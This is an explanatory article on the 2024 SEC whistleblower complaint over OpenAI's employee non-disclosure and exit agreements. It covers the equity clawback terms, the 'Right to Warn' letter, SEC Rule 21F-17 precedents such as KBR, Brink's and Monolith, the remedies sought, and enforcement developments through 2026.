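# The 2024 SEC whistleblower complaint over OpenAI's employee agreements

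## What were OpenAI's agreements, and how did the complaint come about?

In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a confidential complaint against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces investor protection laws. They alleged that OpenAI's contracts with its staff illegally discouraged people from reporting problems to regulators. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed up on 1 July with a seven-page letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, and the press had a copy within two weeks. Nobody has published the complaint itself. Public knowledge of the dispute comes from the letter, Kohn's remarks to reporters, and OpenAI exit papers that journalists had published in May.

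A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids a person to reveal confidential information, and many technology companies use them routinely. A non-disparagement clause forbids a person to criticise the company, even if the criticism is based on public facts. Equity is a stake in the company, and at start-ups it often makes up most of what an employee expects to earn. Employees receive it in scheduled instalments, and once an instalment has "vested", they generally regard it as theirs, like salary they have already been paid.

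### The exit papers

On 17 May 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), published by the news site Vox, reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Anyone who declined to sign or later broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Even admitting that the agreement existed counted as a breach. Five days later Vox ran a second story with some of the underlying documents, then added three versions of the exit papers.

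One version, a 2024 packet that OpenAI (2024) prepared for an employee who had resigned, begins with a letter about final pay, laptops and health insurance. In the same letter the company informs the employee that anyone with vested units (OpenAI's form of equity) must sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". The release follows. All the employee gets for signing it is permission to keep units that have already vested. In return the employee accepts these terms, among others:

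- Paragraph 6: the employee gives up every legal claim arising from the job, including claims for retaliation and for "whistleblowing (under federal or state law)", except those that the law does not let a person waive.
- Paragraph 10: the employee keeps the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". A lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family may know them, but if one of those people talks, the employee is liable.
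- Paragraph 12: the employee discloses no proprietary information without written consent from OpenAI's chief operating officer. The definition runs from trade secrets to "staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies".
- Paragraph 14: the employee makes no disparaging statement to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause has no end date, which is why reporters called it lifelong.
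- Paragraph 11: if the employee breaches these duties, OpenAI can take back whatever the employee received under the agreement, equity included, and recover its legal costs.

Despite the 60 days, the release lapses under paragraph 24 unless the employee signs it within seven. When one departing employee asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days", according to Vox. Another, who asked for two more weeks, got an email warning that not signing "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

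Most people signed. One who refused and hired a lawyer then received a different threat, that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. Because OpenAI was a private company, its staff could not sell their equity on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company arranges. Someone excluded from every tender offer may hold equity worth millions of dollars with no way to sell it. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. But the founding documents of the company that holds the equity gave OpenAI full discretion over who could sell.

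The best-known person to refuse to sign the exit papers is Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. In a May thread about him on the forum LessWrong, started by the user simeon_c, Kokotajlo said he had not signed because he "wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future". He put the equity he gave up at about 85% of his family's net worth, at least, and clarified that the family had given up $85 for every $15 it still had. AIWI's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* values the stake at nearly $2 million, and TIME gives about the same figure. Kokotajlo added that the confidentiality terms he had signed when he joined still applied. Refusing the exit papers therefore left him free to criticise OpenAI but did not let him reveal more about the company's work.

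### OpenAI's retreat

OpenAI backed down within a week. After Piper's first story, a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper they understood this to be a change of policy. On 18 May Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged on X that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He wrote that OpenAI had never used it, that he had not known about it and that he was embarrassed. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

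Those accounts appear to conflict with the documents. Kwon signed the letter with the 60-day condition. Altman signed the equity company's founding documents on 10 April 2023, and they contained the same condition along with a power to reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero. Executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every clause, so Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew about these terms. OpenAI did not answer Vox's question about the apparent contradiction.

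On 22 and 23 May OpenAI made more specific promises. It announced that it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled, and would not cancel, any vested units, whether or not they had signed. If so, Kokotajlo kept his equity, though he had resigned believing he was giving it up. CNBC, which saw the memo, reported that OpenAI would not enforce non-solicitation terms either.

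It is uncertain how many people this freed. AIWI cites a LessWrong post suggesting that more than 500 may have signed, while only five have disclosed that OpenAI released them. OpenAI also backed down voluntarily. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the law that had allowed OpenAI to propose such terms remained in place, and any other AI company could still propose similar ones.

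### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter about the wider problem. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two were from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, four of whom were still at OpenAI. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argued that insiders are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while governments do not, and that broad confidentiality agreements keep them quiet. They thought existing whistleblower protections were insufficient because these "focus on illegal activity", and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

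They asked companies to commit to four principles. A company would not make or enforce agreements that barred criticism about risks, or use vested equity to punish such criticism. It would set up an anonymous channel for staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. It would support open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

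OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also had an anonymous hotline for staff. Some readers thought the letter lacked detail. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times story, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The article also acknowledged that the confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether the signatories had little to report or were not free to report what they knew.

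### The SEC's whistleblower programme

The SEC is a financial regulator, but its whistleblower programme makes it attractive to people with grievances about AI. Congress created the programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. It lets people report possible violations of securities law in confidence and earn money if the case succeeds. An SEC rule under the programme, Rule 21F-17, also forbids anyone from taking action to prevent a person from contacting the agency. A contract that has this effect can therefore itself be a violation, and Kohn's clients built their case on this ground.

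Nearly anyone can use the SEC's whistleblower programme. The SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) defines a whistleblower as a person, or several people acting together, who voluntarily gives the agency original information in writing about a possible violation. Information is original if it comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis and the SEC does not already have it. The person need not work for the company in question, but companies and other organisations cannot be whistleblowers.

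A tip may be anonymous, but an anonymous tipster needs a lawyer to be eligible for an award. The tipster fills in the SEC's form and signs it under penalty of perjury. The lawyer keeps the signed form on file and submits the information to the SEC without the tipster's name, and the SEC deals only with the lawyer. Confidentiality has limits, since the SEC may have to produce identifying documents in a court or administrative proceeding.

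The award is between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected, and is available only if the SEC's action results in sanctions of more than $1 million, according to the SEC's programme page *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*, last updated in September 2025. If the SEC ordered and collected a $5 million penalty, an eligible whistleblower would receive between $500,000 and $1.5 million. By the end of fiscal year 2023 the programme had paid almost $2 billion to nearly 400 people, and the largest single award was $279 million. Awards this large can offset much of the career risk of reporting, so it matters if an employer makes its staff sign away their right to them.

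SEC enforcement staff review each tip and pass the promising ones to investigators. The agency generally does not comment on whether it has opened an investigation, so its silence about a company is weak evidence either way.

### From the complaint to the front page

Kohn (2024) said in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that "one or more whistleblowers" had contacted his firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, about the legality of OpenAI's NDAs. The firm concluded that the agreements violated the Dodd-Frank Act and filed a complaint on behalf of "one or more employees or former employees". It asked the SEC to investigate the contracts and any misconduct they might have deterred employees from disclosing.

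The complaint must have been filed in June, as The Washington Post (2024) reports, because Kohn referred to it in the letter of 1 July. AIWI's case study gives the date as July, probably through confusion with the letter.

A copy of the letter went to Congress, and the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, gave it to the Post, which broke the story on 13 July. His office later shared it with other reporters and said that legally protected whistleblowers had provided it, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Kohn alleged four faults in the contracts, including a requirement that staff get OpenAI's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Post that its whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected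 disclosures" and that the company had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Grassley sent OpenAI written questions in August.

Kohn's firm, KKC, gave its press release a slightly misleading title, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), because it was the letter that leaked, not the complaint. In the same release, the firm insists that the details of the complaint and the identity of the "whistleblower(s)" must remain confidential, and they have. The OpenAI agreements that the whistleblowers attached as exhibits are also unpublished. The number of whistleblowers is unclear. The Washington Post quoted "one of the whistleblowers", which suggests at least two, while Kohn has kept to "one or more". No public evidence connects the complaint to Kokotajlo or to anyone else who signed the June open letter.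 According to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024), the SEC would not tell reporters whether it had received a submission.

The missing exhibits matter because they may not be the same documents as the exit papers from May. In the published version of those papers, paragraph 5 allows the employee to file charges with "any state or federal agency", give it information and take part in its investigations. Paragraph 20 contains a similar carve-out, a sentence that exempts such reports from the contract's restrictions. Under both paragraphs the employee gives up any money that might result, but neither requires OpenAI's permission to report. That is hard to reconcile with Kohn's allegation about consent. He may have had other contracts, since the Post describes employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI's staff also signed confidentiality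 terms when they joined. Or he may have read the same papers more strictly, since paragraph 12 requires written consent for disclosures and has no exception of its own for regulators.

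## Did the agreements break the SEC's whistleblower rule?

The agreements probably broke the rule if they contained the terms Kohn described. The SEC has fined companies over very similar clauses since 2015, and at least one of those companies was private, as OpenAI was. Outsiders cannot check whether the agreements contained those terms, and the exit papers that Vox published support only part of his account.

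### What the rule forbids

Rule 21F-17(a) bars anyone from taking "any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop such communication breaks the rule. Some agreements that protect what lawyers learn from their clients are exempt. The rule took effect in August 2011 and appears in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*.

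The rule's words "no person" are not limited to employers or companies listed on a stock exchange. In *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*, the lawyer Keith Paul Bishop observed that the rule could seemingly apply to anyone and asked whether the SEC's powers extend that far.

A much narrower reading of the rule can still cover OpenAI, because the SEC has already applied the rule to a private company. On 8 September 2023 the SEC (2023) announced a $225,000 settlement with Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) noted that Monolith had fewer than 250 employees. Jason Burt, who ran the SEC's Denver office, said that "both private and public companies" had to avoid agreements that break the rule. It makes sense to cover private companies, since they also sell securities to investors and can defraud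 them.

In the SEC's view, a clause can impede someone even if the company never invokes it. The agency took this position in its first case over a confidentiality agreement, against the Houston engineering company KBR. KBR had witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they would not discuss the interview without authorisation from the company's law department. Anyone who did could lose their job. The SEC acknowledged in *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015) that it knew of no employee whom the statement had stopped from contacting it, and of no attempt by KBR to enforce it. KBR still paid $130,000. Similarly, the SEC found no evidence that Monolith's contracts had discouraged anyone, according to Ballard Spahr.

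A practical reason for reading the rule this way is that the SEC would have difficulty finding someone who believed such a clause and stayed silent. If it had to find that person before it could act, the clauses most effective at silencing people would be the hardest to punish.

Kohn has a history with this precedent. His statement credits his firm with filing the first successful SEC case against restrictive NDAs, in 2015.

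But the rule protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. Norris McLaughlin's *Armored to the Brink* reports that SEC commissioner Hester Peirce warned of this limit twice in 2022, even though she supported the settlement in the second case. A clause that stopped an OpenAI employee from talking to a journalist, or from telling another agency about an unsafe model, would not break this rule on its own.

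Most of the precedents are also settlements. KBR accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings, which, according to a footnote in the order, bind nobody else. The SEC has also won in court, against Collector's Coffee, an online auction platform for sports memorabilia, and its chief executive. In July 2021 the judge rejected their arguments that the SEC had no authority to make the rule and that the rule violated the First Amendment. Later that year the court ruled on the agreements themselves. According to the law firm Proskauer, the company's agreements with investors prohibited them from contacting the SEC, and the company had tried to enforce those agreements. Because it had tried to enforce them, the case does not settle whether a contract's wording alone is enough to break the rule.

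### The four alleged violations

KKC's press release repeats the four faults alleged in the letter. Kohn cites earlier SEC cases in his footnotes to support each one, though some of the cases fit better than others.

Kohn alleges that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. Since a tip to the SEC is almost always unflattering to the company, an employee who has promised never to disparage the company to any third party could reasonably think the promise covers regulators. But Kohn's citation is weak, because the two paragraphs he cites from the SEC's *In the Matter of The Brink's Company* (2022), a case against the cash transport company, are about confidentiality clauses and don't mention disparagement.

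NeuStar, a technology company in Virginia, is a closer match. Its severance agreements barred former employees from any communication with the SEC that "disparages, denigrates, maligns or impugns" the company. This impeded at least one person, according to the SEC's *Company Violated Rule Aimed at Protecting Potential Whistleblowers* (2016), and NeuStar paid $180,000. But NeuStar's clause expressly covered the SEC, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Settles Two More Whistleblower Protection Cases* (2017). Kohn accuses OpenAI only of leaving out an exception for the SEC, which is a lesser fault. The SEC has punished the same omission in confidentiality clauses, so it might well do so here, but this allegation has the least support.

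The allegation about consent is stronger. Employees who ask the company for permission to approach the authorities reveal that they are thinking of reporting it. That defeats the anonymity the SEC offers, and the company can refuse.

Kohn cites four cases on this point, against KBR, BlueLinx, Guggenheim Securities and Brink's, and the Brink's case shows the problem well. Between 2015 and 2019 Brink's hired 2,000 to 3,000 people a year in the United States. Virtually all of them had to promise not to give confidential information to any third party without written authorisation from an executive officer. The definition covered prices, costs, business plans and financial records, which tips to the SEC often contain. In April 2015 an outside lawyer told the company about the KBR case and recommended that public companies consider a carve-out for whistleblowers. A week later Brink's legal department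 in Texas added a $75,000 charge for anyone who broke the contract, plus the company's legal fees, rather than a carve-out. Brink's eventually paid a penalty of $400,000.

OpenAI's exit papers have a similar consent requirement but, unlike the Brink's contract, they also contain carve-outs. In his letter of 1 August, Senator Grassley (2024) asked Altman how many requests OpenAI had received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had allowed each one. An answer of zero would not clear OpenAI, because the clause might have deterred employees from asking.

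Kohn also alleges that OpenAI made employees keep the agreements confidential even though the agreements themselves contained securities violations. If a contract illegally restricts whistleblowing, the contract is the main evidence, and an employee who may not reveal its terms cannot safely show it to the SEC. The exit papers made employees liable if their lawyers disclosed the terms. This could deter people who report anonymously through a lawyer, although the carve-outs in the same papers probably cover a lawyer who reports on a client's behalf.

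Kohn's precedent here is the SEC's case against J.P. Morgan Securities, part of JPMorgan Chase. From March 2020 to July 2023, the firm regularly asked retail clients to sign a confidential release if it had given them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. They had to keep quiet about the settlement, the facts behind it and everything about the account. They could answer questions from the SEC but could not contact it themselves. The firm paid $18 million in January 2024, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024). The case supports Kohn's general point that secrecy about an agreement can keep people from going to the SEC, but it is not a close match for an employment contract, because the people who signed were clients and had to hide much more than a contract's terms.

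The last allegation, about award waivers, is the best documented. A contract that expressly permits reports can still deter them by taking away the award that would offset the risk to a person's career.

The SEC settled a case of this kind with BlueLinx, a building products distributor in Atlanta, for $265,000 on 10 August 2016. The SEC's *Company Paying Penalty for Violating Key Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2016) explains that from mid-2013 BlueLinx had made departing employees give up any whistleblower award or risk losing their severance pay. Kohn lists BlueLinx along with Health Net, BlackRock, HomeStreet and Gaia.

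Oddly, his list leaves out Monolith, which seems to be the closest match. Monolith's separation agreements preserved former employees' right to take part in government investigations, but "not the right to recover money damages" or other individual relief, as quoted in the National Law Review. OpenAI's exit papers have the same structure. Employees who refused to sign also stood to lose more at OpenAI than at BlueLinx, because vested equity was at stake and not just severance pay and benefits.

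The whistleblower policy that OpenAI cited in its defence may not help it much. D. E. Shaw, a hedge fund manager, sent all its staff a similar notice in 2017, telling them they could contact regulators about possible violations without notifying the firm. But it left its employment contracts unchanged until 2019 and its exit releases unchanged until 2023, and the SEC (2023) announced a $10 million penalty on 29 September of that year.

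The SEC objected that the firm made new employees promise not to disclose confidential information unless the firm authorised it or the law required it, with no exception for tips to the SEC. It also objected that, to receive deferred pay sometimes worth millions of dollars, about 400 departing employees had to affirm that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. Nobody has alleged that OpenAI asked for such an affirmation. Still, a general policy would probably not protect OpenAI if its contracts contradicted it, because employees are likely to look at the contract to learn what they may do, particularly when millions of dollars depend on it.

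### Sinister or boilerplate?

In *OpenAI Might Have Lucrative NDAs*, the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine (2024) applied to the affair his old joke about the "easiest lucrative job in finance". In the joke, you join a hedge fund and sign a contract promising not to disclose its secrets "unless required by law". You send the contract to the SEC, which fines the fund $10 million and gives you $3 million, and you keep your job.

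A whistleblower's tip is voluntary, so an exception for legally required disclosures does not cover it. D. E. Shaw's contracts had such an exception but none for voluntary tips.

The sums Levine cites are less typical. KBR, NeuStar, Monolith, BlueLinx and Brink's each paid less than half of the $1 million threshold for a whistleblower award. D. E. Shaw's penalty was over twenty times the previous record for a violation of the rule, according to NYU's *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC's Enforcement*. The cases were also not very frequent. According to a legal alert on JD Supra, there were at least 14 between 2015 and mid-2022, which is about two a year.

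Some people in online forums thought the letter made ordinary sloppiness look sinister. One commenter suggested that OpenAI saw itself as a Silicon Valley company and used a Silicon Valley NDA without consulting the kind of lawyers a finance company would have hired. Another suspected that the whistleblowers were hoping for a share of a standard SEC settlement. Either could be right. The whistleblowers might want money, since Congress designed the whistleblower programme to attract people with that motive.

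Neither point is much of a defence. The rule does not mention intent, and the SEC has not read "to impede" as requiring it, although the phrase could be read that way. The SEC found that KBR's confidentiality statement violated the rule even though KBR was using it before the rule existed and so can hardly have written it to get around the rule.

By 2024 a technology company also had less excuse for thinking that the rule was only for banks. NeuStar and Monolith were both technology companies. The video game maker Activision Blizzard paid $35 million in 2023, partly because it had required departing staff to tell the company if a regulator contacted them, a case that Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) recalls. (That sum also settled a separate charge about Activision's disclosure controls, so it is a poor guide to what an NDA alone might cost.)

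Motive might still affect the penalty. The SEC's order against Brink's describes at length the warnings the company's lawyers received. According to the agency's summary of the case (SEC, 2022), Brink's gave its executives a carve-out in January 2017 but left ordinary employees without one until April 2019. That looks much worse than an oversight. No comparable evidence about OpenAI's lawyers is public.

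Kohn also told The Washington Post that the agreements threatened employees with criminal prosecution under trade secret law if they reported violations to federal authorities. The alleged threat is not one of the four violations listed in the letter, and neither his firm's press release nor his own statement mentions it.

The claim may come from another part of his legal argument. *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (Whistleblower Network News, 2024) reports that the firm's fact sheet also accused OpenAI of potentially violating the Defend Trade Secrets Act. That law gives people immunity from trade secret liability if they disclose a secret to the government in confidence to report a suspected crime, and it expects employers to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. If a contract warned of criminal penalties for taking trade secrets but didn't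 mention the immunity, a lawyer might read it as a threat to prosecute whistleblowers. This explanation is a guess, however. A contract that explicitly threatened to have people prosecuted for going to the authorities would be far worse than anything in the precedents above, and nobody has published one.

Kohn also said in his statement that the agreements "potentially violate federal obstruction of justice laws". The obstruction law he cites in the letter makes it a crime to deliberately harm someone in retaliation for giving law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence. Restrictive wording would not be enough to break that law, because prosecutors would need a victim and proof of intent. The letter's list of violations includes neither.

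### How strong is the case?

If the exhibits contain everything Kohn alleges, OpenAI required employees to get consent before reporting to the government, as Brink's effectively did, and made them waive whistleblower awards, as BlueLinx and Monolith did. Either would normally be enough for the SEC to bring a case. The SEC would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI had a fraud to report, or that OpenAI had ever enforced the clauses.

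OpenAI had started to change its contracts, but that would not matter much either. Kohn calls the agreements "prior NDAs" in the letter, and Law360 could not establish whether they were still in force. But KBR and Brink's both rewrote their contracts before they settled and still paid. OpenAI's promises of May 2024 also dealt mainly with disparagement and vested equity, and dropping a non-disparagement clause does not restore an employee's right to an award.

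If the exhibits are the exit papers that Vox published, the carve-outs make the allegations about consent and disparagement much weaker. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a reasonable employee would read the document as a whole, and the SEC could reply that a frightened employee with seven days to sign might not. The allegation about the award waiver would still stand, and under the Monolith precedent the waiver could be enough for a violation by itself. Monolith's penalty was only $225,000, although the SEC took into account the company's efforts to fix the problem.

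The answer could depend on the confidentiality terms that staff signed when they joined. If these required OpenAI's consent to disclose information and made no exception for whistleblowers, its position would resemble that of Brink's or D. E. Shaw, whatever its exit papers allowed. The SEC would also want to know how many people signed each version and when, which is not public. If OpenAI contested the case instead of settling, a court would have to decide whether a clause that nobody had enforced was an "action to impede".

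## What remedies were sought, and what happened?

The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect OpenAI's contracts, fine the company, make it tell its staff about their rights, and undo the effect of the old terms. As of December 2026, there is no public sign that the SEC has done any of this, and it has announced no investigation, order or award. OpenAI changed some of its terms under public pressure.

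### The four requests

Kohn first asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every contract containing an NDA. Law360 reports that this covered agreements with investors as well as employment and severance agreements. Investors can be whistleblowers too, and the agreements in the Collector's Coffee case were with investors. The whistleblowers had supplied some contracts as exhibits, but probably did not have every version OpenAI had used. With the full set, the SEC could work out which versions lacked a carve-out, how many people had signed each and when.

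He also wanted OpenAI to notify all past and current employees of the violations and of their right to report to the SEC confidentially and anonymously. This would probably have had the most practical effect, because someone who left OpenAI in 2022 has no reason to read the company's current exit papers and may still believe that the old ones forbid contacting a regulator.

Kohn's model was the 2015 KBR settlement. KBR agreed to make reasonable efforts to contact employees in the United States who had signed its confidentiality statement since August 2011. It would send them the SEC's order and a statement that they did not need its general counsel's permission to approach any government agency. That went further than the SEC's rule requires. A similar notice from OpenAI would tell an engineer with a safety concern that she could take it to any government agency, even if the concern had nothing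 to do with securities.

The third request, as quoted by The Washington Post, was for a fine for "each improper agreement". The fourth was for OpenAI to cure the "chilling effect" of its past practices, which KKC describes as correcting a culture of secrecy. This is the vaguest of the four requests, and although the SEC can order a company to stop breaking a rule, it can't easily make managers welcome bad news. The news site Legal Dive interpreted the request as including redress for people the old agreements had harmed, for example by costing them severance pay. At OpenAI the equivalent would be lost equity, which the company says it never cancelled.

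Whistleblower Network News gives a somewhat different list that includes awards for people who report illegal NDAs. Those items are addressed to companies in general and do not match the letter.

OpenAI had already promised reforms when Kohn wrote, but he argued that the SEC should still act, as it had with KBR. Changing the wording of future agreements doesn't help people already bound by earlier ones, and Kohn said OpenAI had used a large number of improper agreements over a long period. He also wanted to send a message to other AI companies. A company has little reason to avoid illegal terms if it can use them until a reporter finds them and then drop them without penalty.

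A company that expects a fine whatever it does has less reason to fix its agreements before the SEC contacts it. The SEC usually addresses this by taking reforms into account when it settles, as it did with Monolith.

Kohn based one argument on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which he read as requiring agencies such as the SEC to enforce existing law against AI companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so that argument no longer applies. Kohn had used the order to explain why a financial regulator should treat AI as urgent, but the SEC's rule does not depend on it.

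### What would a fine be worth?

Fines under this rule can be very small. On 22 May 2026 the shoe retailer Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000 because about 148 departing employees had signed away their right to whistleblower awards, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026). That is roughly $1,000 per agreement. The law firm Debevoise writes in *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) that the SEC may be moving towards a formula for such penalties.

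At the same rate of $1,000 per agreement, OpenAI would be fined $500,000 for 500 exit agreements, which is close to the number that AIWI's case study suggests former employees may have signed. The whistleblowers would then receive nothing, because an award requires sanctions of more than $1 million. To pass that threshold, the SEC would have to find more than 1,000 improper agreements, which it might do if it also counted the confidentiality terms that people signed when they joined.

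The $1,000 rate does not fit the older cases. Brink's paid $400,000 for roughly 8,000 contracts or more, or at most about $50 per contract. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million. If OpenAI paid that much, the whistleblower award would be between $1.8 million and $5.4 million, shared if more than one whistleblower qualified.

The whistleblowers were not guaranteed the maximum award of 30 per cent. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency has presumed since December 2020 that a whistleblower should get the full 30 per cent if the award is unlikely to exceed $5 million and nothing counts against the person, such as a long delay in reporting. A $10 million penalty like D. E. Shaw's would therefore normally bring an award of $3 million. Thirty per cent of an $18 million penalty would be $5.4 million, which is over the limit, so the SEC would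 have to set the percentage based on the facts of the case.

Awards also come only from money the SEC collects. In one case in fiscal 2025, the SEC granted an award but paid nothing because it had not yet collected anything. Collection would hardly be a problem with OpenAI, which Fortune (2026) reported was worth $852 billion. Even an $18 million fine, about 0.002 per cent of that value, would barely hurt the company. The bad publicity and a notice to every former employee would probably matter more to OpenAI.

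### OpenAI's answers to Congress

OpenAI first responded in a statement from Hannah Wong to The Washington Post. The statement directly addressed only one of the four allegations, the one about disparagement. It did not mention award waivers, consent requirements or the secrecy of the agreements.

On 22 July 2024, five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii sent Altman twelve questions, mostly about safety testing and cybersecurity. They asked whether OpenAI would stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements and remove any other terms it could use to punish critics, such as its power to exclude people from tender offers.

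In his reply on 31 July, Jason Kwon promised the senators that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees, except mutual ones, according to NDTV (2024). He also told them that OpenAI had sent staff a follow-up message and updated the relevant documents that month, and that its employee handbook made clear that staff could report to any government agency. These changes partly met Kohn's requests, and OpenAI made them without an order from the SEC. It is unclear whether the new documents also dropped the award waiver, the best-supported of Kohn's allegations.

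The next day Grassley sent Altman three questions, with answers due by 15 August. His staff had already spoken to OpenAI's on 19 and 29 July and asked for records. He asked about employees who had sought permission to talk to the authorities, whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023. He also requested copies of the new agreements and the basis and outcome of each investigation. A full answer to the last question would have shown whether the SEC had acted on the complaint by then.

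On 8 August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan also wrote to Altman, asking for a reply by 22 August. Their best question was which document would govern if the employee handbook conflicted with an employee's contract, because after the D. E. Shaw case, a handbook that left the old agreements unchanged might not be enough. They also asked how many reports OpenAI's anonymous hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had penalised anyone for using it.

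Any answers OpenAI gave to Grassley, or to Warren and Trahan, do not appear to be public. The lawmakers had sent requests rather than subpoenas, so OpenAI had no legal duty to answer.

The dispute over speaking out at OpenAI resumed in October 2026, when three recently fired employees said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI disputed this and said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. Later that month, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Nothing public links these firings to the 2024 complaint, but they suggest a limit to OpenAI's reforms, because OpenAI can let former staff criticise it and still fire current staff over confidential information.

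### The SEC's silence

Kohn told The Washington Post in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint. The Post did not describe the response, which may have been only an acknowledgement. The SEC declined to comment, so it is unknown whether the agency opened an investigation.

A settlement would be easier to detect, because the SEC publishes its orders and one against OpenAI would be widely reported. According to Debevoise, Foot Locker's settlement was the first of its kind since January 2025, which rules out one with OpenAI in the months between. No order against OpenAI from before or after that period has come to light either. The SEC pays awards only after a successful enforcement action, so the whistleblowers have almost certainly received nothing for this complaint.

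The SEC could have investigated OpenAI and closed the inquiry without the public knowing. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the SEC closed 1,095 matters without bringing a case in fiscal 2025, the first year in which it disclosed that number. An inquiry into OpenAI could be among them, or it could still be open. The SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so it could act on agreements signed in early 2024 until early 2029. Foot Locker settled almost two years after it stopped using its last award waivers.

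OpenAI's planned stock market listing might eventually bring some information out. Fortune reported that the company filed confidentially in June 2026. The public version of the filing must describe material legal proceedings, meaning ones important enough to matter to investors. But a case likely to end in a fine of a few hundred thousand dollars would hardly be material to a company of OpenAI's size, so the SEC may have acted even if the filing doesn't mention its rule.

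### Enforcement under Paul Atkins

Kohn addressed his letter to Gensler, an SEC chair who was keen on this kind of case. Gensler resigned on 20 January 2025, and Paul Atkins took over on 21 April. As an SEC commissioner in the 2000s, Atkins had been openly sceptical of large corporate fines, arguing that shareholders bear most of the cost. Fischman, Reisner and colleagues, lawyers at Paul, Weiss, quote him as wanting to focus on "cases of genuine harm and bad acts" rather than technical violations of record-keeping rules. A complaint about contract wording, with no known fraud and no investor losses, does not fit those priorities well.

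SEC enforcement actions have fallen sharply. The agency brought 456 in fiscal 2025, which ended that September, down 22 per cent from the previous year, according to Cooley. A private count cited by Fischman and colleagues found 56 actions against public companies and their subsidiaries that year, 52 of them before Gensler left. In fiscal 2026 the total fell to 348, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Reports $1.095 Billion in Fiscal 2026 Ordered Relief* (2026). Actions against public companies fell by 71 per cent, as Randall (2026) reported in *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*. OpenAI is not a public company, but the same enforcement division would have to take up its case.

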